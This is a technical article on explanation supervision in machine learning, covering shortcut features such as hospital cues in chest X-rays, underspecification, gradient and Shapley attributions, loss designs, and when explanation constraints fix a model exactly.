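# Training models to match target explanations: when explanation constraints fix a model and when they leave it underdetermined

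## What it means to supervise a model's explanations

Explanation supervision trains machine-learning models on reasons as well as answers. In ordinary supervised learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels paired with its inputs. Explanation supervision also requires an explanation, either computed from the model or written by it, to come close to a target explanation. The target may come from a radiologist who outlines the diseased part of a scan, from a rule, or from another model. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists several names for the practice, including explanation-guided learning, attention supervision, explanation alignment and learning from explanation.

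People use this method because labels often fit more than one rule. Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on radiographs from Indiana as well. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, against about 1% of the NIH images. Because of this difference, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is 0.5.) A separate network could also tell which hospital an image came from for more than 99.9% of the images from both sites, partly from a metal token that technicians place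 in the corner of the frame.

The pneumonia network seems to have exploited this. Its AUC was 0.931 on pooled images from the two hospitals, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Zech and colleagues then resampled the data, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying the difference between the two hospitals' rates. With equal rates, AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network had learned to use the hospital as a cue. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported a similar problem in COVID-19 classifiers,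 which lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems.

Here the appearance of the lungs is a *core feature*, one the model should use. The hospital is a *shortcut*, a feature that merely correlates with the label in the training data. A shortcut can be spread across an image. In a sample of NIH images, most image regions were each enough for the network to recognize the hospital, so a model trained to ignore the metal token could probably still use the shortcut.

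### When the labels leave the choice open

Sometimes a shortcut does help predict the labels. Hospital predicted pneumonia in the pooled data, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse there. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes another medical example, in which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which reduced their risk. Using the rule to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. People who impose a constraint to rule out this sort of shortcut have to accept lower accuracy on data like the training data.

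In other cases, the rules fit the labels equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data from the training distribution. A good predictor may well be among them, but selecting by that error alone gives no basis for choosing it over the others.

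To show that this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Their accuracy varied much more on heavily pixelated versions of the images, where the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

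D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example is closer to the mathematics that follows. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, meaning they rise and fall together across people, so a linear predictor can use one variant or its neighbor with little effect on accuracy. They built 1,000 such predictors of eye pressure, each using different representatives from the clusters of correlated variants. The predictors performed about equally well on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and the British results poorly predicted which would do well there (a rank correlation of 0.135).

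When two rules fit the labels equally well, training can still consistently favor one, and nothing guarantees that it will favor the one based on the core feature. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a set of tiny color images that either of two rules could classify perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a color and the three top-middle pixels all differed in color; in the other class, neither condition held. Their network learned the corner rule from every random start they tried.

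### The two-feature example

In the smallest version of the problem, two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the training data, and the label is $y = x_1$. Suppose $x_1$ is the core feature and $x_2$ the shortcut. A model can't learn which is which from the labels, because $y = x_2$ also holds for every training example.

Training also needs a *hypothesis class*, the set of models from which it may choose. Let the class be the linear models without an intercept, $h(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. On a training input $(t, t)$ the output is $(w_1 + w_2)t$ and the label is $t$. As long as some $t$ is not zero, a model fits the data perfectly exactly when

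$$w_1 + w_2 = 1.$$

The equation $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ has two unknowns, so its solutions form a line. The weights $(1, 0)$ use only the core feature, $(0, 1)$ use only the shortcut, and $(3, -2)$ triple the core feature and subtract twice the shortcut, which nobody would want. Every solution has zero training error. At the input $(1, 0)$, where the core feature is 1 and the shortcut is 0, a model's output is $w_1$, so these three models return 1, 0 and 3.

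More data of the same kind would not help, since each new example repeats the same equation. D'Amour and colleagues describe an epidemic model with this structure, in which early case counts determine only the difference between the transmission rate and the reciprocal of the infectious period. Pairs of values with the same difference fit the early data equally well but forecast peaks that are orders of magnitude apart.

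In the two-feature case, the arbitrary choice of starting weights determines which solution gradient descent on squared error reaches, and therefore how much the model relies on the shortcut. For the example $(t, t)$, the loss has the same derivative with respect to $w_1$ and $w_2$, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Training that starts at $(0, 0)$ ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$, while training that starts at $(0.6, -0.2)$ ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$.

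### Explanations as functions, targets as constraints

To constrain explanations one needs a definition of them. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat an explanation as a function $g(h, x)$, which takes a model $h$ and an input $x$ and returns a list of numbers. An *explanation constraint* then requires that

$$g(h, x) \in C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of explanations that the supervisor permits at $x$. The set can be loose. One of their examples asks only that the output respond more strongly to feature 1 than to feature 2. It can also be strict. A *mask* marks the features that the model should not rely on at a given input, and the corresponding $C(x)$ contains only explanations that score those features zero. In principle the constraint applies at every input. In practice annotators supply $C(x)$ for a finite sample, and a model can satisfy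 it there and break it elsewhere. Pukdee and colleagues prove results about how much that matters, under assumptions about the class of models.

Most of the theory concerns *attributions*, which score each input feature's contribution to a prediction. Three kinds of attribution recur throughout the literature.

The **input gradient** is the vector of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly:

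$$\nabla_x h(x) = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

The gradient takes little compute, but it can mislead because it reflects only how the function behaves right around the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the variable is responsible for the whole output.

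Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, compares the input with a *baseline* $x'$, a neutral reference such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(h, x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

These scores have the property of *completeness*: they add up to $h(x) - h(x')$.

The **Shapley value** comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint cost among players. Here the players are the features. Put them in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives; the Shapley value is the average change over all orders. With $N$ the set of features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present,

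$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N| - |S| - 1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. One convention sets absent features to their baseline values. With this convention, the Shapley value agrees with Integrated Gradients on a linear model. For the two-feature example at the input $(1, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$, all three attributions equal $(w_1, w_2)$. The two methods can differ on other functions, such as $\min(x_1, x_2)$. At the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who point out this difference, call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The choice matters for supervision because a target of zero for $x_2$ would be satisfied under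 Integrated Gradients and violated under Shapley.

The treatment of absent features matters just as much. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the usual implementation of Shapley values for models. Its definition handles absent features by averaging the model's output over the data, conditional on the values of the present features. Because this average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee often assume that the features are independent. For a linear model, the score of feature $j$ is then $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that the conditional version can give a large score to a feature that the model never uses.

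Anyone who supervises SHAP values has to specify which version they mean, as the two-feature example shows. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in the data, either feature determines the other, and the conditional version splits the credit equally whether the weights are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ or $(3, -2)$. Every model that fits the labels receives the same scores, so no target for those scores could distinguish the models. Under the independence shortcut, the scores depend on the weights, so a target can distinguish them.

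### Fixed and underdetermined

Labels and explanation constraints *fix* a model within a hypothesis class if at least one model in the class satisfies them all and every model that does so computes the same function. Statisticians call such a model identified. If two models in the class satisfy them all but return different outputs for some input, the labels and constraints leave the model *underdetermined*.

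Whether constraints fix a model or leave it underdetermined depends on the model class. In the two-feature example, removing $x_2$ from the inputs leaves only models of the form $h(x) = w_1x_1$, and the labels alone then fix the model. If the class instead contains all smooth functions of two variables, the labels determine nothing about the model away from the line $x_1 = x_2$.

The definition concerns functions because requiring unique parameters would be too strict. Swapping two hidden neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves the function unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue many such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.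 Networks with different architectures can also compute the same function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes when discussing pruning and compression. Input gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function, so constraints on them cannot distinguish such networks. Constraints on internal activations can, because one function can go with many different patterns of hidden activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) examines how this happens.

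Two models compute the same function only if they agree at every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the data. All the models with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ agree wherever $x_1 = x_2$, so they give the same outputs on any held-out test set from the same distribution, however large. If every future input also had equal features, nobody would need an explanation constraint to choose among them. The choice matters at *off-data* inputs such as $(1, 0)$, which are unlike anything in the data distribution. A scan from a new hospital can be off-data if the old link between site and disease no longer holds there.

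### Origins of the method

Learning from explanations is older than modern neural networks. In the *explanation-based learning* of the 1980s, a program used a symbolic theory of its domain to work out why a single example belonged to a concept, and kept the general conditions on which that reasoning depended. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986) proposed a unifying framework for such programs in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, and DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in *Explanation-Based Learning* that it missed aspects of the systems their own group was building. In the early 1990s, Mitchell and Thrun extended the approach to neural networks in *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*. They used previously trained networks that modeled the effects of a simulated robot's actions to explain each new example, and derived from the explanation the slope that the target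 function should have there. A new network then learned from both the slopes and the observed values. In *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1993) reported that this method needed significantly fewer examples than standard training and tolerated errors in the prior knowledge. The method already supervised input gradients, using targets derived from other networks. Ross and colleagues revived the approach in 2017 with masks that people could supply and a different aim, which was to steer a network away from rules that fit the labels for the wrong reasons. They reasoned that if an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what the model depends on, then changing the explanation should also change the model's behavior, and they added a penalty on the masked input gradients to the training loss.

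## How target explanations enter the training loss

The loss that Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 has three terms. Write $\hat y_{nk}$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$ on training example $n$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

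The left term is cross-entropy, the ordinary prediction loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the correct labels. The right term is weight decay, which discourages large weights $\theta_i$. The middle term encodes the explanation target. The mask entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the network should not rely on feature $d$ in example $n$, and the loss then grows with the square of the input gradient for that feature. Otherwise $A_{nd}$ is 0 and this term does not penalize the gradient. An example without annotations has a row of zeros and adds nothing to this term, so people don't have to annotate all the data.

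This kind of mask can only push gradients toward zero. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on relevant features instead but decided against it. A confident network can have small gradients even on features it depends on, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

They differentiated log probabilities because this worked best in practice, and summed over the classes because the results were slightly more stable. With two classes, the sum has a side effect. If $p$ is the probability of one class and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

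$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1 - 2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}.$$

The penalty is therefore nearly at full strength for confident predictions and zero at $p = 0.5$, no matter how strongly the masked feature affects the prediction there.

### One training step

The two-feature example shows how the terms interact. Mask $x_2$, use squared error in place of cross-entropy, and leave out weight decay. On the example $(1, 1)$ with label 1, the loss is

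$$(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2 + \lambda w_2^2 .$$

Training starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$ with $\lambda = 1$ and a step size of 0.1. The model already fits the label, so only the penalty has a nonzero gradient, and the first step lowers $w_2$ to 0.4. The output is now 0.9, below the label. In the next step, the prediction term raises both weights by 0.02 and the penalty lowers $w_2$ by 0.08, giving $(0.52, 0.34)$. Training continues toward $(1, 0)$, the only point where both terms are zero. Without the penalty, the weights would have stayed at $(0.5, 0.5)$.

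In a linear model the input gradient is simply the weight. In a network it depends on all the weights and on the input, so each training step has to compute it first. A forward pass gives the predictions, and a backward pass to the inputs gives the input gradient. The program squares the masked entries, adds them to the prediction loss and differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Since the total already contains a derivative, this last operation takes the gradient of a gradient. For a single hidden unit, $h(x) = v\,\sigma(ux)$, the slope is $vu\,\sigma'(ux)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is

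$$v\,\sigma'(ux) + vux\,\sigma''(ux).$$

With the ReLU activation, $\sigma''$ is zero except at the kink, so the penalty's gradient doesn't reflect how changing the weights would switch units on or off. The penalty can still shrink the slopes of active units.

The extra pass takes more time and memory. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, measured both on a small digit-recognition task. With the penalty, an epoch took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7, and peak memory rose by about 70%.

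### The 2017 experiments

Ross and colleagues began with their tiny color images, on which the unpenalized network always learned the corner rule. When they applied the penalty to the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. The switch was gradual, with the network using both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths. A full switch took about 1,000 annotated examples, 5% of the data, although 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated examples.

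Masks could also reduce how much data the network needed. With everything except the corners masked, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, while training on labels alone took almost 10,000. Masking the corners instead lowered accuracy when the training set was small, perhaps because the top-row rule is harder to learn.

Two other datasets contained a shortcut that stopped working at test time. Decoy MNIST adds a gray square to one corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network trained on labels alone scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. With the squares masked, its test accuracy matched the 96% it reached on digits without squares. The Iris-Cancer dataset joins measurements of iris flowers to breast cancer records so that the flower features also predict the diagnosis. Accuracy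 was 92% on ordinary test data but 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the flower features from the test set. After training with those features masked, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

They also used newsgroup posts, but only to compare explanation methods and to look for alternative models without using annotations. They did not test human-supplied masks on text.

These conditions were favorable because the masks were exact and each shortcut occupied its own pixels or columns. Anyone who knew about a shortcut could therefore have deleted it. Tao and Shokri (2025) make this objection in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, arguing that removing a known shortcut is simpler and more effective. Ross and colleagues kept the features because human masks may be imprecise. A feature can also be misleading in one example and useful in another, which rules out deleting it everywhere.

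### Zeros or a full map

An explanation target of zero rules out relying on some features but doesn't determine which of the others the model uses. Rieger and colleagues found this with a collection of skin-lesion photographs. Colored patches appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones, so they penalized reliance on the patches. The collection has another shortcut, because doctors often place a ruler next to a lesion they believe is cancerous. By a rough count, rulers appear in 13% of malignant and 5% of benign images. The networks learned to use the ruler both with and without the patch penalty.

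Tao and Shokri tested the problem on small training sets. They trained networks to distinguish drawings of triangular-headed foxes from drawings of round-headed cats, and tested them on the heads alone. With 100 training images, networks trained on labels averaged 62.3% accuracy and those with the 2017 penalty averaged 60.6%. With 500 images, the penalty helped a little (79.5% against 76.4%). Tao and Shokri's own method reached 81.3% with 100 images and 89.0% with 500. It alternates label training with a step that pulls the network's internal features for the whole image toward its features for the highlighted region alone.

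A full map sets a target for every part of the input, but the supervisor still has to decide how much each part should count. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses that use a bounding box around the object as the target.

| Loss | Effect inside the box | Effect outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | Pushes every score toward the maximum | Pushes positive scores toward zero |
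| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Pushes every score toward the maximum | None |
| RRR* (the 2017 penalty, for any attribution) | None | Pushes positive and negative scores toward zero |
| Energy | Raises the box's share of the positive scores, in any arrangement | Lowers the outside share |

All four losses rescale the attributions, so none determines their overall size. All except RRR* also ignore negative scores, so they still let a network use the background as evidence *against* a class.

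Boxes are easier to draw than exact outlines, but they always include some background. L1 rewards the network for filling the whole box, while the Energy loss lets it concentrate on the object. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results worsened with L1 but hardly changed with Energy. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) raises the same concern about medical scans, where filling a box would mean spreading the evidence over healthy tissue. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) handles imprecise human annotations by matching blurred, lower-resolution versions of the two maps, which constrains roughly where the evidence should lie but not its fine detail.

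It is hard to pick a best loss from such comparisons because each loss tends to score highest on the measure it resembles. The Energy loss gave the largest share of attribution inside the box, which it directly optimizes, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap with the box. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) found that the form of the loss had a strong effect on explanation quality and almost none on accuracy.

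Rao and colleagues' more informative test used Waterbirds-100, in which every training photo shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, while the test photos mix them. They supplied bounding boxes for only 1% of the training images. Accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. They then trained the network to classify the background instead, using the region outside the box as the target, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8% with Energy. They could therefore use the same photographs and boxes to steer a network toward either the bird or the background, although many errors remained in both cases.

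### Which explanation to supervise

Any differentiable attribution can replace the input gradient in the loss. The choice affects which kinds of reliance the penalty can reach.

Penalties on individual pixels fail when the shortcut and the core feature share the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues built such a case by giving each digit class its own color in training and inverting the colors for the test. An ordinary network and one trained with the 2017 penalty both scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers instead used *contextual decomposition*, which splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of features and a remainder. Carrying this split through the network gives an output of $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the group's score. The loss penalizes the difference between $\beta$ and its target, but only for groups that someone has listed.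 Setting the target to zero for single pixels, which carry color but no shape, raised accuracy to 31.0%.

The method also worked on movie reviews. Rieger and colleagues altered the training reviews so that "she" appeared only in positive ones and "he" only in negative ones. Penalizing reliance on these pronouns raised accuracy from 64.2% to 78.0% on test reviews that contained them.

Rieger and colleagues' skin-lesion results were less decisive. On images without patches, their contextual decomposition penalty raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89, but leaving the patch images out of training gave 0.88. The 2017 penalty did much worse, at 0.75. Memory limits forced them to run it with small batches and a low learning rate, and to skip a wider search over settings, so this is weak evidence against gradient penalties. Contextual decomposition needs no gradient of a gradient, yet on the small digit task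 it was slower than the 2017 penalty, at 17.1 seconds per pass. It is more efficient mainly when the early layers of a large network stay frozen.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a correction can also enter training as data. The system explains a prediction with LIME, which alters parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. A user marks the parts that should not have mattered, and the system adds copies of the input to the training data with those parts randomized and the label unchanged. In the two-feature example, one copy such as $(1, 0)$ with label 1 is enough, since it requires $w_1 = 1$ and the original data then require $w_2 = 0$. The approach works even for models without gradients, but the model learns to ignore only the kinds of alteration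 that appear in the copies.

The experiment used pictures of clothing with decoy squares and a simulated user who made no mistakes. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per image and 85% with three. The 2017 penalty also reached 85%.

For plant images, Schramowski and colleagues moved the 2017 penalty from the input to the last convolutional layer, where the explanation method Grad-CAM builds coarse heatmaps by weighting the layer's activations by their gradients. Their network detected leaf disease in hyperspectral images with 99% accuracy, largely by relying on the nutrient gel around the leaf. Penalizing the background reduced accuracy to 95%. When they replaced the background in the test images with average values from the full images, the original network's accuracy fell to 50% and the penalized network's to 82%. With ordinary color images, no setting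 they tried completely removed the network's reliance on the background. Supervising a late layer is limited because each of its cells draws on a large area of the image, so information about the background can reach cells that lie over the leaf.

Supervising explanations at later layers can speed up training. Rao and colleagues found that supervising a middle layer improved explanations at the input about as much as supervising those explanations directly, and training was 1.7 times faster.

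Other researchers supervise attention weights, which determine how much a network draws on each word or image region. Rieger and colleagues caution that attention is often not the same as an explanation. A target for the weights does not determine what information the network takes from each word or region, or how later layers use it.

### Where targets come from

Human annotation is the most direct source of target explanations and often the most expensive. Tao and Shokri cite crowdsourcing prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box, and expert annotators cost more. A few annotations may have a large effect. Rao and colleagues used boxes on just 25 photographs to raise the share of attribution inside the box by up to 23 percentage points, while F1, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. Rules cost even less than human annotation. Rieger and colleagues found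 the skin patches by segmenting each image and selecting regions whose color differed from typical Caucasian skin. This rule might well fail on darker skin.

Segmentation models can outline objects in any photograph, but they don't identify which object matters to the task. In one example from *From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlined mostly the surroundings of some dogs. Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on eight image datasets with different target explanations. Compared with using no explanation loss, matching SAM's masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets, and the average fell from 82.8% to 82.1%. SAM's masks improved accuracy on only two datasets and AUC on four, although Hong and colleagues write that the masks improved performance. A cruder target, the brightness of each pixel, gave an average accuracy of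 82.4% and beat SAM on six datasets. The differences are small and reported without error bars, but SAM's masks evidently guided these classifiers no better than brightness did.

Hong and colleagues address this by training a second network to produce the masks. It learns to keep only the regions that make the classifier confident of the correct label. The two networks take turns training, and the classifier learns to match its explanations to the latest masks. Average accuracy rose to 84.2%. When they trained on one photo collection and tested on another, the method came first among five methods in 8 of 12 pairings, though in one pairing it scored 65.8% against 73.4% for ordinary training. The masks depend on the classifier's confidence and add no outside knowledge about which feature is the core one, so they are likely to include a shortcut that the classifier already uses.

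*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) used a larger language model to produce word scores for training a small text classifier. When LIME produced the scores, it gave high scores to words that similar classes share. For example, it would pick out "set" and "alarm" in a request to set an alarm, but "alarm" also appears in a request to check an alarm, where the informative word is "check". The classes with overlapping keywords were mostly the ones that ordinary training already confused. To get more distinctive scores, the paper gives the language model the full list of possible labels, hides random words and measures how the probability of the correct label changes. It then combines these scores with LIME scores and with Integrated Gradients scores from a small classifier trained on labels alone.

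| Target | Accuracy, 5 examples per class | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy with misleading keywords, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.1% | 93.0% | 77.9% |
| LIME | 78.5% | 92.8% | 75.9% |
| Label-aware | 78.8% | 93.4% | 78.2% |
| Combined | 78.6% | 93.5% | 85.0% |

These results are for customer questions to a bank. The paper warns that LIME's targets could make confusion between classes worse, but training with them still beat training without a target. The strong result for Integrated Gradients is harder to explain by the quality of the reasons, since those targets came from a model trained on only the same labels. Some of the benefit may come from matching any reasonable map, which is why later experiments include random targets as a control. The combined scores did far better against misleading keywords, but the keyword lists for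 that test came from the label-aware scores, which may have favored the method.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

An explanation constraint excludes every model that violates it. A penalty only makes violations more costly, so the optimizer can accept a worse explanation in return for better predictions. In the two-feature example there was no conflict, because one model had zero error on both counts. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, that the label is $y = x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and that the supervisor masks $x_2$. The expected loss is

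$$(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 0.5)^2 + \lambda w_2^2,$$

and its minimum lies at $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5/(1 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the model keeps half of its reliance on the masked feature, and with $\lambda = 9$ a tenth. No finite $\lambda$ removes it. A strict constraint would set $w_2 = 0$ and accept a squared error of 0.25.

In networks too, the slopes of the prediction loss and the weighted explanation loss must cancel wherever training settles, and they can do so while neither loss is at its minimum. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) addresses explanations that match human reasons better for some groups of people than for others. It argues that improving predictions need not narrow this gap, because the slopes of the two objectives are generally not proportional. Tao and Shokri add that opposing slopes can slow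 training or leave it in a poor local optimum, so they alternate between the two objectives. They acknowledge that their method, too, can't force a model to use only the right reasons, and attribute this to using losses instead of constrained optimization.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts relative to the prediction loss. The usual method is to pick the value with the best accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this selects a weak penalty, because relying on the shortcut still improves accuracy. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction and explanation terms have similar magnitudes. In their tests, an error of a factor of ten did little harm, but a penalty that was much too strong reduced the network to guessing. The size of the explanation loss also varies between setups. In *Right for the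 Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one explanation loss ranged from about the size of the classification loss to a hundred times smaller, so a $\lambda$ copied from another experiment could leave the target with almost no influence.

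## When explanation constraints fix a model exactly

Whether only one model can match every label and explanation target exactly depends on the hypothesis class and on how many inputs have explanation targets. Linear models need explanation targets on the fewest inputs.

### Linear models

A linear model with an intercept has the form

$$h(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

and its input gradient is $(w_1, \dots, w_d)$ at every input. One full gradient, at any input, therefore gives all the weights. One label $y$ at an input $x$ then gives the intercept, $b = y - w \cdot x$. Labels alone would take at least $d + 1$ examples. In an experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the target was the exact gradient of the true linear model, which left only the intercept to learn. Both methods that used the gradient had much lower error than training on labels alone.

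A label here means a numerical output. A class label such as "malignant" gives only the sign of the output, so even when the weights are known, it restricts the intercept only to a range of values.

A mask carries less information than a full gradient, because it only sets one weight to zero. In the two-feature example, suppose the model may also have an intercept, and the training data contain the label 0 at $(0, 0)$ and the label 1 at $(1, 1)$. With $x_2$ masked, the constraints are

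$$b = 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b = 1, \qquad w_2 = 0.$$

The only solution is $w_1 = 1$ with intercept 0, so the model is $h(x) = x_1$. The annotator could have applied the mask at any input with the same result, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

The labels still allow one weight to increase if the other decreases by the same amount, and the mask removes this one remaining freedom. If a third feature always equaled the other two, masking $x_2$ would leave $w_1 + w_3 = 1$, and the model would still be underdetermined. In general, consistent labels and masks fix a linear model when they supply as many independent equations as there are unknown weights and intercepts.

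### Other restricted classes

Slopes can also replace labels in other small families. A cubic polynomial in one variable has four coefficients, so four labels determine it, as do two labels and the slopes at the same two inputs. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, prove that knowing derivatives as well as outputs never raises the number of inputs needed to fix a function within a family, and give examples of families where it lowers that number.

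A more surprising case is a neural network with one hidden layer. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, came to it from a concern about secrecy, since a company that publishes gradient explanations may give away its model. They studied networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where each of the $m$ hidden units switches on at a flat boundary, $A_i \cdot x = 0$. Between boundaries the function is linear, and its gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the active units. Crossing the boundary of unit $i$ changes the gradient by $w_iA_i$ or $-w_iA_i$.

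Their algorithm searches along a random line for the places where the gradient changes, and records each jump. The jump is the same whichever side of the boundary the unit is active on. For example, $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$ both have a slope that rises by 1 at zero. The algorithm then queries the outputs at $2m$ chosen inputs and solves a set of linear equations for the missing signs. With high probability it recovers the function exactly, and the number of queries grows like $m \log m$, regardless of the number of input features. The proof requires the vectors $A_i$ to be linearly independent, so the network can't have more hidden units than input features.

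Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, include this work among 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. The result is less practical for explanation supervision, because the algorithm chooses its own inputs and places pairs of them very close together on either side of a boundary. Annotators usually mark inputs from an existing dataset, which may contain nothing on one side of a boundary.

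### Gradients known everywhere

If the supervisor gives the full gradient at every input, the class no longer has to be small. Take any smooth path $\gamma$ from an input $p$ to an input $q$. By the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which Strang and Herman, in *Conservative Vector Fields*, derive from the chain rule,

$$h(q) - h(p) = \int_0^1 \nabla h(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\, dt.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the gradients along the path. Two models with the same gradients throughout a connected region, meaning one where a path inside the region joins any two points, can therefore differ only by a constant. A single label then fixes the constant. If the target gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, for example, the straight path from the origin to $(a, b)$ gives

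$$h(a, b) - h(0, 0) = \int_0^1 (tb \cdot a + ta \cdot b)\, dt = ab,$$

so the model is $x_1x_2$ plus a constant.

When the region consists of separate pieces, each piece needs its own label, because gradients determine differences in output only along paths within the region. The output also has to be continuous. A decision tree's output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists, and trees with very different predictions have the same gradients. The result still applies to ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks but no jumps.

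A mask that covers every input can also be enough, even though it specifies only part of the gradient. Let the class contain all smooth functions of two variables, and suppose the data contain the label $y = t$ at $(t, t)$ for every number $t$. If the slope in $x_2$ is zero at every input in the plane, moving from $(a, b)$ to $(a, a)$ leaves the output unchanged, so

$$h(a, b) = h(a, a) = a.$$

The model is again $x_1$. This time the mask has to hold at inputs outside the data, since the path from $(a, b)$ to $(a, a)$ leaves the line where the data lie.

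### Gradients that no function has

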